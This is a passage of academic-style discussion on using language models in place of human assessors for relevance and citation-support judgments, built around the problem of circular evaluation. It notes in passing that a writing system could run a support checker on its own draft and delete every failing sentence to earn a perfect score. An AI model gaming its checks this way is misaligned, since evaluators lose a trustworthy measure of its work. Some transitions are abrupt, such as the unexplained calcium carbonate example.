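The best-known arguments against replacing human assessors with language models are in Ian Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) and Clarke and Dietz's *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024). Their central objection is that the evaluation becomes circular. A search engine also predicts which documents are relevant, so scoring it against a model's labels only measures how far the two systems agree. An engine built on the same model would get excellent scores, while one that found relevant documents the model had mislabelled would lose marks. Without human labels, there would be no independent standard to reveal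 the mistake.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) adds that relevance ultimately depends on what human users judge to be relevant. It also gives two possible replies to the charge of circularity. The model that labels the documents might be too expensive to use as a search engine, or it might have information that the search engine lacks.

Circularity applies just as much to checking support. A writing system can run the checker on its own draft and delete every sentence that fails, guaranteeing a perfect score from that checker. The reply about expense doesn't work here, because small checkers take little enough compute to run on every draft. The reply about information works only if the checker reads more of the source than the writer did, but research agents can often open the full page themselves.

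AutoAIS lacked the expert's background knowledge, so it rejected the claim about calcium carbonate. A system that writes well for experts could therefore score badly.

The argument from human users is weaker for support than for relevance. Relevance depends on what a particular person wants, whereas two people who disagree about support can point to words in the same passage. That resolves many disagreements, such as those over a wrong date, but not how much inference to allow, since AIS defines support by what a reader would accept.

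In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI rater beat untrained people by almost 13 points, but the researchers could measure this only because trained people had supplied the correct answers. People can provide a similar independent standard for a citation checker by labeling only a random sample of claims, provided that they read the source before seeing the checker's verdict.
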